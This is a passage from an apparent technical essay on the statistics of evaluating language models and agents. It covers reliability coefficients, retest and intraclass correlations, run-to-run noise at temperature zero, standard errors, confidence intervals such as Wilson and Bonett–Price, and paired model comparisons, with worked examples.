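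A habit of answering in a certain way can also make scores on different questions vary together. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) examined questionnaires that ask models how far they agree with statements. On some, agreeing almost always raises the score, so a model that tends to agree with everything looks consistently high on the trait. Others reverse up to half of their statements, so that agreeing with those lowers the score. The study found that the apparent consistency of models' answers depended almost entirely on how well a questionnaire separated the trait from such a habit.

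An internal consistency coefficient can stay high even when a test's questions change in what they demand, as an experiment by Tam and colleagues shows. They replaced the correct answers to suitable MMLU questions with "None of the above", so that a model had to reject every specific answer. DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 90.8% to 65.7%, and other models also did much worse. Yet the average KR-20 in the four subject groups was still between 0.93 and 0.96.

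Factor analysis, which tests how many common factors are needed to explain the data, is a more direct check. Federiakin applied it to the first version of the Hugging Face leaderboard, treating each benchmark as a single question. A single factor fitted the scores rather poorly. Most of the benchmarks seemed to measure something similar, but TruthfulQA, which tests whether models resist common biases, differed from the rest.

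### Correction for attenuation

Spearman's correction for attenuation estimates the correlation between the true scores on two tests by solving this equation for it:

Corr(X, Y) = Corr(true scores) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

The equation holds if the errors on the two tests are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, the square root is at least 0.75 on MMLU-Pro. If the true correlation between two models' instability across questions were 0.30, the observed correlation would therefore be at least 0.22.

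Unreliable data have a much stronger effect. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared language-model judges with human raters. It split the raters at random within each occupation, and the two sets of occupation averages had a median correlation of 0.049. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.093 for the averages of all the raters. Even a perfect measure of the underlying occupation scores would then be expected to correlate with those averages at only √0.093, or about 0.30. The study stresses that this limit depends on assumptions about error and that the reliability is uncertain. The interval for the split-half correlation, 0.010 to 0.087, corresponds to limits between 0.14 and 0.40. A low correlation between a judge and these raters would therefore be weak evidence against the judge.

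### Can error explain the gap between short and long benchmarks?

*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (Gignac and Ilić, 2025) analysed the results of 591 models on HellaSwag and Winogrande, which test common sense, and on GSM8K. It selected about 60 questions from each benchmark to make a short form. Omega was 0.96 for the short form of Winogrande and 0.99 for the other two. Scores on the short forms correlated at about 0.90 with scores on the full benchmarks.

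Random error can hardly explain why that correlation is only 0.90. If the true scores on the short and full versions correlated perfectly, the observed correlation would equal the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, so that product would be 0.81. The full benchmark's reliability would then have to be 0.81 / 0.96 = 0.84 if the short form's were 0.96, or 0.82 if it were 0.99. Either way, the full benchmark would have to be much less reliable than 60 of its own questions. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions with equal variances, a reliability of 0.83 would mean an average correlation between questions of only about 0.005.

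Omega might instead be too high. Questions that happen to correlate in one group of models are more likely to be selected, and some of that correlation will disappear in another group. The study's abstract describes a single set of 591 models and mentions no separate set for checking reliability, so the study probably used the same models to select questions and to estimate reliability.

However, the inflation is probably too small for error alone to explain the 0.90. With 60 questions, a coefficient of 0.96 requires an average correlation between questions of about 0.29. Across 591 independent models, two unrelated questions would typically show a chance correlation of only about 1/√591, or 0.04. If the full benchmark is almost perfectly reliable, explaining the 0.90 by error alone requires the short form's true reliability to be about 0.82, which corresponds to an average correlation of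 0.07. Chance would then have had to raise that average from 0.07 to 0.29, which is conceivable only if the 591 models come from so few families that they amount to a far smaller sample.

More likely, the short and full versions measure somewhat different mixtures of skills, or the relation between their scores is curved. A curve would be fairly harmless. If the short version spreads out the scores of middling models and compresses those of the best and worst, it can rank the models almost exactly as the full benchmark does and still have a linear correlation of 0.90 with it. A different mixture of skills would matter more, since a developer could then improve the short score without improving the full one equally. Comparing the two rankings would help distinguish these explanations.

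Testing the short forms on new families of models would show how much of omega came from the selection of questions. The questionnaire study with 25 models did a partial test. It chose questions using half of its runs and recalculated alpha on the other half, where the values were 0.931 to 0.972, almost the same as before. This rules out luck with particular answers but not with particular models, because both halves contained the same 25 models. Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024) used data from more than 5,000 models to choose the most informative of 28,632 questions in six benchmarks. Chance has less influence on a selection based on that many models, although related models provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

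### Using the table to find flawed questions

The same table can reveal questions that don't fit with the rest. The usual statistic is the item–rest correlation, which correlates success on a question with the score on the other questions. In the six-model example, A and E answered Q5 correctly. A is the best model, but E got only one other question right, and B, C and D missed Q5 despite doing better than E on the other questions. Q5's item–rest correlation is −0.09. Correlating Q5 with the total score gives +0.27, because the total includes Q5 itself. This inflation matters less on a long benchmark. *WirelessBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work on wireless networks, uses the item–rest version and flags questions below 0.15.

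Removing Q5 raises KR-20 from 0.50 to 0.67, but that doesn't prove the question is faulty. It may test a different skill, or E may have guessed, so someone has to read the question to judge whether it's faulty.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used such statistics to decide which questions experts should read first. They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its total score. If the total contains everything that the answers reveal about a model's ability, all models lie on one scale and a better model is more likely to succeed on every question, so success on any two questions should never correlate negatively. A question that correlates negatively with many others breaks this rule, possibly because its answer key is wrong and strong models lose the point.

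The study covered nine benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models each. For each benchmark, experts reviewed the 50 questions that looked most suspicious based on their average tetrachoric correlation with the other questions. This statistic estimates the correlation between two continuous abilities, assuming that an answer is right only when the ability behind it passes a threshold. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 questions had real flaws.

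Earlier reviewers had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid, and their list provides a test of the correlation statistics. The statistics found these questions faster than simpler methods, such as looking for questions on which models disagree, though no single statistic found them all. Using the statistics, an expert found 16 more invalid questions that the reviewers had missed. Some flaws were in the grading. For example, on a question about what some popsicles and ice cream bars cost, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00".

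The 84% would be more informative beside the share of flawed questions in a random sample. That share can be high. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions of GSM8K, human inspection showed that about 30 were invalid, nearly all because of grading. The method also cannot detect a flaw that affects every model equally. If all models fail a question because its answer key is wrong, the question's column contains only zeros and has no correlation with anything.

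A valid question about a rare skill can have a low correlation with the rest. Removing all such questions would raise alpha but make the benchmark narrower, so the statistics are better suited to choosing questions for review than to deleting them automatically. They also need a varied set of models. On GSM8K, the share of flagged questions that were actually flawed rose with the number of models and the number of organisations that made them. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

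### How uncertain is alpha when there are few models?

Many benchmark studies test far fewer models than that, and their coefficients can be very imprecise. Alpha can also be written with the mean squares from the analysis of variance:

alpha = 1 − (residual mean square / mean square for models)

For the four models discussed earlier, this is 1 − 0.158 / 0.533 = 0.70. On a long benchmark, the residual mean square is fairly precise because it comes from thousands of cells. The mean square for models depends on the spread of only N scores, and adding questions does not increase N.

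If the models are a random sample and the effects are roughly normally distributed, the ratio (1 − true alpha) / (1 − estimated alpha) follows an F distribution with N − 1 and (N − 1)(n − 1) degrees of freedom. For the six models and five questions, the 95% interval around 0.50 runs from −0.64 to 0.92, so the data say almost nothing about reliability. The next table gives intervals for a benchmark with a very large number of questions:

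| Number of models | 95% interval if alpha is 0.70 | 95% interval if alpha is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.16 to 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.37 to 0.91 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 30 | 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.61 to 0.78 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

With ten models, an alpha of 0.95 is good evidence of high reliability, but if alpha is 0.70, the true reliability could be anywhere from poor to excellent.

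Running the same models repeatedly is no substitute for testing more models. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of authoritarian tendencies in language models, tested 17 models ten times each and calculated alpha from a table in which every repetition had its own row. For an alpha of 0.95, a formula that treats the 170 rows as independent models gives an interval of 0.94 to 0.96. If the models' answers barely change between repetitions, the interval should be based on 17 models, which widens it to 0.91 to 0.98. Resampling whole models, with all their repetitions, avoids making the interval too narrow.

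## How much does a score change when the same test is run again?

Running the same benchmark a second time gives more direct evidence about one part of the error than internal consistency does. The questions stay the same, so any change in a model's score must come from something else.

### Retest reliability

Retest reliability is the correlation across models between the scores from two runs of the same test. With X₁ and X₂ for the two sets of scores,

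retest reliability = Cov(X₁, X₂) / √[Var(X₁) × Var(X₂)]

Here is an example with four models. The last column gives each model's average score over all questions like those in the benchmark. A real tester would not know this average.

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average over all similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 22 | 26 |
| B | 40 | 38 | 47 |
| C | 60 | 62 | 66 |
| D | 80 | 78 | 85 |

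Every score changes by 2 points between the runs, which is small compared with the differences between models. The score variances are 500 and 464 and the covariance is 480, so the retest correlation is 480 / √(500 × 464), or 0.997. But every score in both runs is 4 to 9 points below the model's generalized accuracy, because the benchmark happens to contain hard questions and both runs use the same ones.

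The variance components show what a rerun leaves out. The model effect M, the question effect Q and the interaction MQ are the same in both runs, and only the residual R changes. Q cancels in the correlation, which leaves

retest reliability = [Var(M) + Var(MQ)/n] / [Var(M) + Var(MQ)/n + Var(R)/n]

Retest reliability is the right coefficient for benchmark accuracy. It is too high for generalized accuracy because its numerator includes Var(MQ)/n, which should be counted as error in that case.

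A rerun also captures the effects of servers and software, but only if they vary between runs. Two runs an hour apart may have the same server load. If the runs are months apart, the provider may have changed the model, which would change the true score too. The rerun must also generate new answers, because reusing stored answers from the first run would make the scores look perfectly consistent.

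### The intraclass correlation

Suppose an overloaded server cost every model in the table 10 points in a second run, so that the scores fell from 20, 40, 60 and 80 to 10, 30, 50 and 70. The retest correlation would be exactly 1. The intraclass correlation (ICC), in its simplest form, counts such a shift as error. It is a share of variance:

ICC = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

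If each group contains one model's scores from repeated runs, the ICC estimates how reliably a single run separates the models. It is 0.997 for the original two runs, like the correlation, but would be 0.93 after the 10-point fall.

Researchers can also group results in other ways, and the coefficient then answers a different question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, calculated a separate ICC for each agent, with one group for each question. They mostly ran every question 64 times. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches, files and calculations, the ICC ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest level to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74 across eight models. (The abstract gives 0.71 as the maximum, but the detailed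 results include 0.735 for GPT-4o with web search.)

An ICC of this kind is high if an agent nearly always succeeds on some questions and nearly always fails on others. It does not measure how reliably a benchmark ranks agents. Suppose one agent has a 30% chance of success on every question and another has a 70% chance. Neither agent's chance of success varies between questions, so both have an ICC of zero. But on 1,000 questions their scores will be close to 30% and 70% in every run, and their ranking will almost never change.

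In the study, seven models answered the same 50 GAIA questions, with ICCs between 0.67 and 0.77. Their average accuracies ranged from 13% to 59%, with a standard deviation of about 15 points. Based on the variances within questions, a model's score on the 50 questions varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. A rough estimate of retest reliability across the models, calculated from these figures, is 15² / (15² + 3.3²), or about 0.95.

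A low ICC doesn't imply a large error in an agent's score. On the 26 questions of GAIA's hardest level, GPT-4o had an ICC of 0.30 and GPT-5 had 0.63. But the reported variances imply that GPT-4o's score would vary between runs by about 4 points and GPT-5's by about 6. GPT-4o's ICC is low mainly because the model averaged only 6.6%, which left little variance between questions.

For this reason, I would not follow the study's advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC also improves. With web search, GPT-5 scored 77% on FRAMES and GPT-4o scored 64%, although GPT-5 had the lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74). By the same kind of calculation, a single run of each would put GPT-5 ahead about 99% of the time on these questions. The ICC is still useful when someone needs an agent to give the same result each time on a particular task.

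The estimated ICC can also depend on the number of trials. Mustahsan and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ICC on GAIA's easiest level fell from 0.65 with two trials per question to 0.56 with 64, and concluded that such estimates need 8 to 16 trials to stabilize. Most of this fall comes from their formula. They estimate the variance between questions from the variance of each question's average result, but chance inflates that variance by the variance within questions divided by the number of trials. The usual estimator subtracts this amount. Theirs leaves it in, which would raise a true ICC of 0.56 to about 0.64 with two trials, close to the 0.65 they found.

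Averaging over 64 trials does not remove the error that comes from the choice of questions. For GPT-4o on the 53 questions of the easiest level, averaging reduces rerun noise to about half a percentage point. The 95% interval for its accuracy is still 14% to 31%, almost entirely because a different set of 53 questions could be easier or harder.

### Repeated runs of agents

An agent may take dozens of steps on a task, and each step depends on the ones before, so a chance difference early on can change the result. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much scores vary between runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a problem in real software. They combined three open-weight models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Across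 the combinations, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, and the gap between the lowest and highest of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 points.

Retest reliability was still about 0.99 at temperature zero, because the six pairs of model and scaffold had widely spread averages, from 16% to 64%. But two of the six, which used the same model with different scaffolds, averaged 20.4% and 19.2%, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.5 points. A single run of each would put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Developers have to make this kind of comparison to find out whether a new scaffold helps. By the study's calculation, at the typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36.

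Results on single tasks change much more than the total, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts it would solve 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so more than a third of the tasks would have mixed results. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs with GPT-4 all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, although the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports a task on which the same model's scores ranged from 0.000 to 0.679 in three runs from an identical starting state.

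A Princeton University study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), examined consistency across more models, 15 in its final version. The first version covered 14 models in 500 benchmark runs, according to *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan. Each model attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 tasks from τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, five times under the same conditions. Other runs used reworded instructions, tool failures or changed data formats, so they don't count as retests here. The study uses "reliability" in the engineering sense, to mean a combination of consistency, robustness and well-founded confidence, rather than a share of variance as in classical test theory.

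Its measure of outcome consistency for one task is

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. It equals 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Averaged over tasks, it ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. The first version of the study reported 0.30 to 0.75, but its formula mistakenly gave zero to any task with mixed results. Those lower figures were in effect the share of tasks on which all five attempts agreed.

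With only five attempts, chance agreement raises the consistency score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each task would average 0.20 instead of zero. Corrected for this, a consistency of 0.55 corresponds to a standard deviation between runs of about 3 points on the benchmark with 165 tasks and 7 points on the one with 26. These figures are rough because the tracker appears to average the two benchmarks. An agent can also be consistent without being accurate. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had a consistency of 0.80 because it mostly failed the same tasks each time.

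Retest reliability can be low when the agents perform similarly. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave coding agents a program that predicts which flights will leave late and asked them to improve it. They scored each resulting program by its AUC on a million flights the agents never saw. The AUC is the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a punctual one. Three agents worked with two models each, and each of the six pairings did the task 52 times.

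The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, while the spread between the six pairings' averages was 0.0095. If that spread is a standard deviation, the retest reliability of a single run is 0.0095² / (0.0095² + 0.0107²), or 0.44. If it is the distance from best to worst, the reliability is lower. Comparisons based on three runs of each pairing put the weaker one ahead 28% to 44% of the time. The scores varied mainly because the agents wrote programs of different quality from run to run. Scoring added very little noise, since retraining a finished program changed its AUC by only about 0.0002.

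All 52 runs of a pairing used flights from the same years, so they could not show how the results depended on the choice of years. The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the million test flights were also from 2006. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored the same programs on flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same score

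Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation between runs at temperature zero as at the recommended settings, although in theory a model at temperature zero should always give the same answer. Temperature zero clearly did not remove the noise, but standard deviations from ten runs are too imprecise to show that it added any.

One cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits and rounded after each step, it would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100 but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the additions. In an analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying server load as the main reason the same request gets different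 answers.

These differences are tiny, and the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) usually stays the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the differences on several types of chip and found them negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between about 0.2 and 0.8. If two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that choice.

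Bjarnason and colleagues give an example in which two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run planned to search for a particular piece of code, looked in only one file, and put its change in the wrong place. The other planned to check the source code in general, searched a whole directory, and solved the task. Short multiple-choice answers give runs fewer chances to diverge, but large effects also occur outside agent tasks. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy at temperature zero changed by double-digit percentages between runs.

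Scores may also change for reasons other than rounding. Agents on GAIA use the live web, where pages can change between runs. Any tool may also respond too slowly. Mustahsan and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it took more than 120 seconds, so a slow connection could lower a score. Some reasoning models have no temperature setting, and the Princeton group ran them with the providers' default settings.

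Software can remove the rounding differences by making each calculation independent of the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a system that does this, though it slows a model down by 34% on average. The system can also reproduce answers at higher temperatures if the tester fixes the random seed. Reproducible answers help developers find software faults, because they can repeat a failure exactly.

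A repeatable score can still contain error. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and with one seed it gets 74 right. Every rerun with that seed will give 74%, and if the tester fixes the seed for all models, the retest correlation will be 1. But the model's true score over all seeds is 70%, so the score has an error of 4 points that rerunning with the same seed can't reveal. Another seed might give 67%, and averaging over several seeds would reduce the error.

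Setting the temperature to zero can also change the true score substantially. In the SWE-bench experiments, DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, averaged 31.4% with one scaffold at its recommended temperature of 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature zero. Even if every run at temperature zero gave the same score, that score would underestimate this agent's performance at its recommended setting by about 11 points.

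## How large is the error in one model's score?

Reliability coefficients have no units, so nobody can read from them how many points a model's score is likely to be off. The standard error of measurement (SEM) gives this figure. It follows from the definition of reliability as 1 − Var(E) / Var(X), which rearranges to

Var(E) = Var(X) × (1 − reliability)

SEM = standard deviation of scores × √(1 − reliability)

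The six models that answered five questions had a score variance of 1.667 and a KR-20 of 0.50. Their squared SEM is 1.667 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.833, so the SEM is 0.91 questions, or 18 percentage points. On a more realistic benchmark, where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and alpha is 0.95, the SEM would be 3.4 points.

Like alpha itself, an SEM calculated from alpha suits generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy it can be much too large.

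### The standard error that laboratories report

AI developers who publish error bars usually calculate them from one model's answers, without using any other model's results:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

If a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, a single right-or-wrong result has a variance of p(1 − p), and averaging n independent results divides that variance by n. A model that scores 80% on 500 questions therefore has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%.

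Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a more general formula that also works for partial credit. It treats the questions as a random draw from an infinitely large population, so its target is generalized accuracy. With sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score,

standard error = √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n(n − 1))]

For right-or-wrong questions this becomes √[p(1 − p) / (n − 1)]. Replacing n with n − 1 raises the standard error by 0.1% for 500 questions and by 12% for five. The formula assumes the questions are independent. Groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, need a clustered standard error, which can be much larger.

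Miller notes that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the p(1 − p) formula throughout, even for fractional scores. This tends to make the intervals too wide, because scores with a given average vary most when each is either 0 or 1. Suppose a model scores 0.4 on half of 100 questions and 0.8 on the other half. Its average is 0.6, and the p(1 − p) formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, compared with 2.0 from the general formula.

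### Why the two errors differ

In the 1950s Frederic Lord worked out the error variance of one test-taker's score by treating the questions as a random sample from a large pool. If x is the number of correct answers, then

Lord's error variance = x(n − x) / (n − 1)

This is the square of Miller's standard error for right-or-wrong questions, converted from a share of questions to a number of questions. For the six models it gives:

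| Model | Score | Error variance | Standard error, in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| D | 3 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| E | 2 | 1.50 | 1.22 |
| F | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average error variance, 1.083, is 0.25 higher than the squared SEM, 0.833, because the questions differ in difficulty. The shares of correct answers were 0.83, 0.83, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.33, with an average of 0.6. Their squared distances from that average add up to 0.2, and multiplying by n / (n − 1), here 5/4, gives 0.25.

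Lord's variance includes this amount because it measures absolute error, while the SEM based on KR-20 measures relative error and leaves it out. Lee and Harris point out that absolute error does not exist in classical test theory, so Lord's model connects that theory to generalizability theory.

The split depends on whether the score variance is calculated with N or N − 1 as the divisor. With N − 1, the variance rises to 2.0 and the squared SEM to 1.0, so question difficulty accounts for only 0.083 of the 1.083. This split is the better estimate for a wider population of models, because with only six models, some of the apparent differences in difficulty are due to chance.

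### Error at different score levels

The standard error depends on p(1 − p), which is largest at a score of 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. On 100 questions, the standard error is 5.0 points for a score of 50%, 4.0 for 80%, 3.0 for 90% and 2.2 for 95%. It is small at high scores because a model can only average 95% if it is very likely to succeed on most questions, and nearly certain results vary little.

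Psychometricians call the error at a particular score level the conditional standard error of measurement (conditional SEM). A group's squared SEM is the average of its members' squared conditional SEMs, so an SEM from a varied group of models will usually be too large for a model near the top of the scale and too small for one in the middle.

Lord's formula gives conditional errors, but they are absolute errors. In 1957 Keats proposed multiplying all of Lord's variances by one factor, chosen so that their average agrees with KR-20. For the six models the factor is 0.833 / 1.083 = 0.77, which lowers the standard error of models C, D and E from 1.22 questions to 1.07. Lee and Harris also describe an approximation that subtracts the same amount from every variance. It can fail at the ends of the scale. Here it would lower model A's variance from 0 to -0.25, and a variance cannot be negative.

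Lee, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Investigation of Various Reliability Statistics*, compared these methods on a real examination. They divided 80 multiple-choice questions into two balanced forms of 40 and used the answers of 3,000 people. Lord's error estimates were larger than the relative ones, which nearly matched those from Keats's correction. The curve of errors estimated directly from the two forms was bumpier, but it also rose in the middle and fell at both ends. Coefficient alpha was 0.874 for one form and 0.870 for the other, and scores on the two forms correlated at 0.874, so an SEM based on alpha would have been about right for this test. Everyone answered all 80 questions in one session, so the comparison covers only the error from the choice of questions.

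### Few questions and scores near 0% or 100%

Lord's formula gives model A's perfect score of five a standard error of zero, but a model with a true accuracy of 80% would get all five questions right about a third of the time. The formula is wrong here because it uses the observed score in place of the unknown true score.

The usual 95% interval has the same weakness. It also relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent values approximately follows a bell curve. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the interval on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests for each, at four sizes from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method can also give absurd intervals, such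 as 85% to 105% for 19 correct answers out of 20, or an interval with no width for 20 out of 20.

The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It considers every possible true accuracy p and keeps those that are compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that each p would imply:

|observed score − p| ≤ 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

The Wilson interval is 76% to 99% for a score of 19 out of 20, and 84% to 100% for 20 out of 20. Bowyer and colleagues found that it performed well in small samples, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, the two intervals are almost the same.

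*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) examined how often 95% confidence intervals contain the true accuracy (their coverage) at different test lengths. The usual interval's coverage was consistently below 95%, and was lowest for short tests and high accuracies. The Wilson interval's coverage was mostly within 2.5 points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, for 11 questions and a true accuracy of 95%. A model of that accuracy gets nine or fewer right about 10% of the time, and the Wilson interval for nine correct answers ends just below 95%. The usual interval's coverage in this case is only about 43%, because the model gets all 11 right 57% of the time and the interval then shrinks to the single value 100%.

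The Clopper–Pearson interval almost always reaches 95% coverage, but it is wider than Wilson's. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* describes the extra width as a modest drawback.

The bootstrap, another popular method, draws new samples from the observed results with replacement and measures how much their averages vary. If a model's score is perfect, every new sample is also perfect, so the interval has zero width. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 questions, after simulations in which they were too narrow under nearly all conditions. For a single score on right-or-wrong questions, Arawjo also recommends the Wilson interval.

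Miller recommends the central limit theorem for benchmarks with many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of questions, but they decline to name a minimum because it depends on the situation. An evaluator can avoid having to choose a minimum by always using the Wilson interval, which is safer and gives nearly the same result on large benchmarks. For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the usual interval is 77.5% to 82.5% and Wilson's is 77.4% to 82.4%.

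### Comparing two models on the same questions

If two models answer different questions, the variance of the difference between their scores is the sum of their separate variances. If they answer the same questions, an analyst can subtract one model's result from the other's on each question and apply Miller's general formula to the differences. The variance then becomes

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

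The covariance is positive if the models tend to succeed on the same questions. In Miller's example, two fictional models score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The standard error of the difference is 0.96 points without pairing and 0.68 with it.

For right-or-wrong questions, the paired error depends mainly on how often the models disagree. Models A and B in the six-model table disagree only on Q5, and the squared standard error of the difference between their scores is 1.0. B and E disagree on four questions, and theirs is 4.0. The average over all 15 pairs is 2.0.

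This is exactly twice the square of the SEM of 1.0, which comes from dividing by N − 1. The match holds for any complete table because subtracting one model's results from another's removes the question effects and leaves the relative error from both models. A typical standard error for a difference is therefore √2 times the SEM. The smaller SEM, 0.91, comes from dividing by N, so its square has to be multiplied by N / (N − 1) before doubling.

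Without pairing, the average over the 15 pairs would be 2 × 1.083 = 2.17. Pairing hardly helps here because the six models differ too much in which questions are hard for them.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns about a shortcut for planning paired comparisons. Some analysts calculate the number of questions from a standard effect size for two separate groups, then multiply that number by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. For small differences, this gives about half the number of questions needed.

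The usual 95% interval can also mislead when two models are compared on a short benchmark. Suppose two models answer the same 50 questions and disagree on four, all of which the first model gets right. The usual interval for the difference runs from 0.4 to 15.6 points, which seems to show that the first model is better. But when two equally good models disagree on four questions, one of them will get all four right one time in eight. An interval by Bonett and Price allows for this by adding one imaginary disagreement in each direction. It runs from −1.3 to 16.7 points, so the result could easily be chance.

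Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method for small paired comparisons, which did better than the other methods they tried. However, they drew the simulated accuracies and correlations from the same distributions that the method assumes, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right coverage on average. Arawjo tested the method on a wider range of simulated data and on samples from real benchmarks, and found that the Bonett–Price interval had better worst-case coverage, produced fewer false positives and ran much faster. The Bayesian method also deteriorated beyond about 125 questions, probably because it draws 10,000 random guesses at the accuracies and correlation, and fewer of these guesses fit the data as the number of questions grows. Arawjo's results make Bonett–Price the better default for right-or-wrong questions.

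### Answering each question several times

Besides prediction noise, which corresponds to the residual, a score contains what Wang calls data noise. This comes from the choice of questions and consists of question effects and interactions. If a model answers every question K times and the analyst averages the results, then

variance of the score = (data variance + prediction variance / K) / n

Miller works through a case in which a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. This distribution has variance 1/12. On a question with success probability x, a single answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 across questions. With one answer per question, the total variance is therefore 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4. The last column of the table applies this to a benchmark of 100 questions.

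| Answers per question (K) | Reduction in variance | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5.0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 2/3 | 2.9 |

The analyst has to average the answers to each question, then calculate the standard error across the 100 averages. Treating the 600 answers as independent results would understate the standard error as 2.0 points instead of 3.3. Asking 600 different questions once each would actually reduce it to 2.0 points, so new questions, if available, are a better use of a fixed number of answers than repeated ones.

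For some multiple-choice tests, the evaluator can read the probability that the model assigns to the correct option. This removes prediction noise completely, just as sampling unlimited answers to each question would. It doesn't work when a model reasons at length before answering.

Setting the temperature to zero also removes prediction noise in theory, but it doesn't make the score more precise in Miller's example, where the questions are true-or-false and need only a one-word answer. Every success probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0, which raises the data variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The standard error on 100 questions is still 5.0 points, and repeating the questions no longer reduces it.

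Repetition helps more in paired comparisons, because pairing already removes much of the data noise. Miller gives a formula for the smallest true difference that a test will detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference:

detectable difference = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ²_A / K + σ²_B / K) / n]

The two σ² terms are the models' prediction variances, and ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' success probabilities. If both models' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and correlate at 0.5, then ω² = 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one then lowers the smallest detectable difference from 12.9 to 6.8 points.

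Miller's own figures are 13.2 and 7.5 because the paper mistakenly uses 1/9 for ω². The same error affects its estimate that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions without prediction noise. The correct number under its assumptions is 727.

### How much noise do real benchmarks contain?

Wang measured these quantities for more than 100,000 pairs of models, using millions of answers to individual questions. On many benchmarks, the difference between two models of similar accuracy had about the same variance as one model's score:

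Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A) = p(1 − p)

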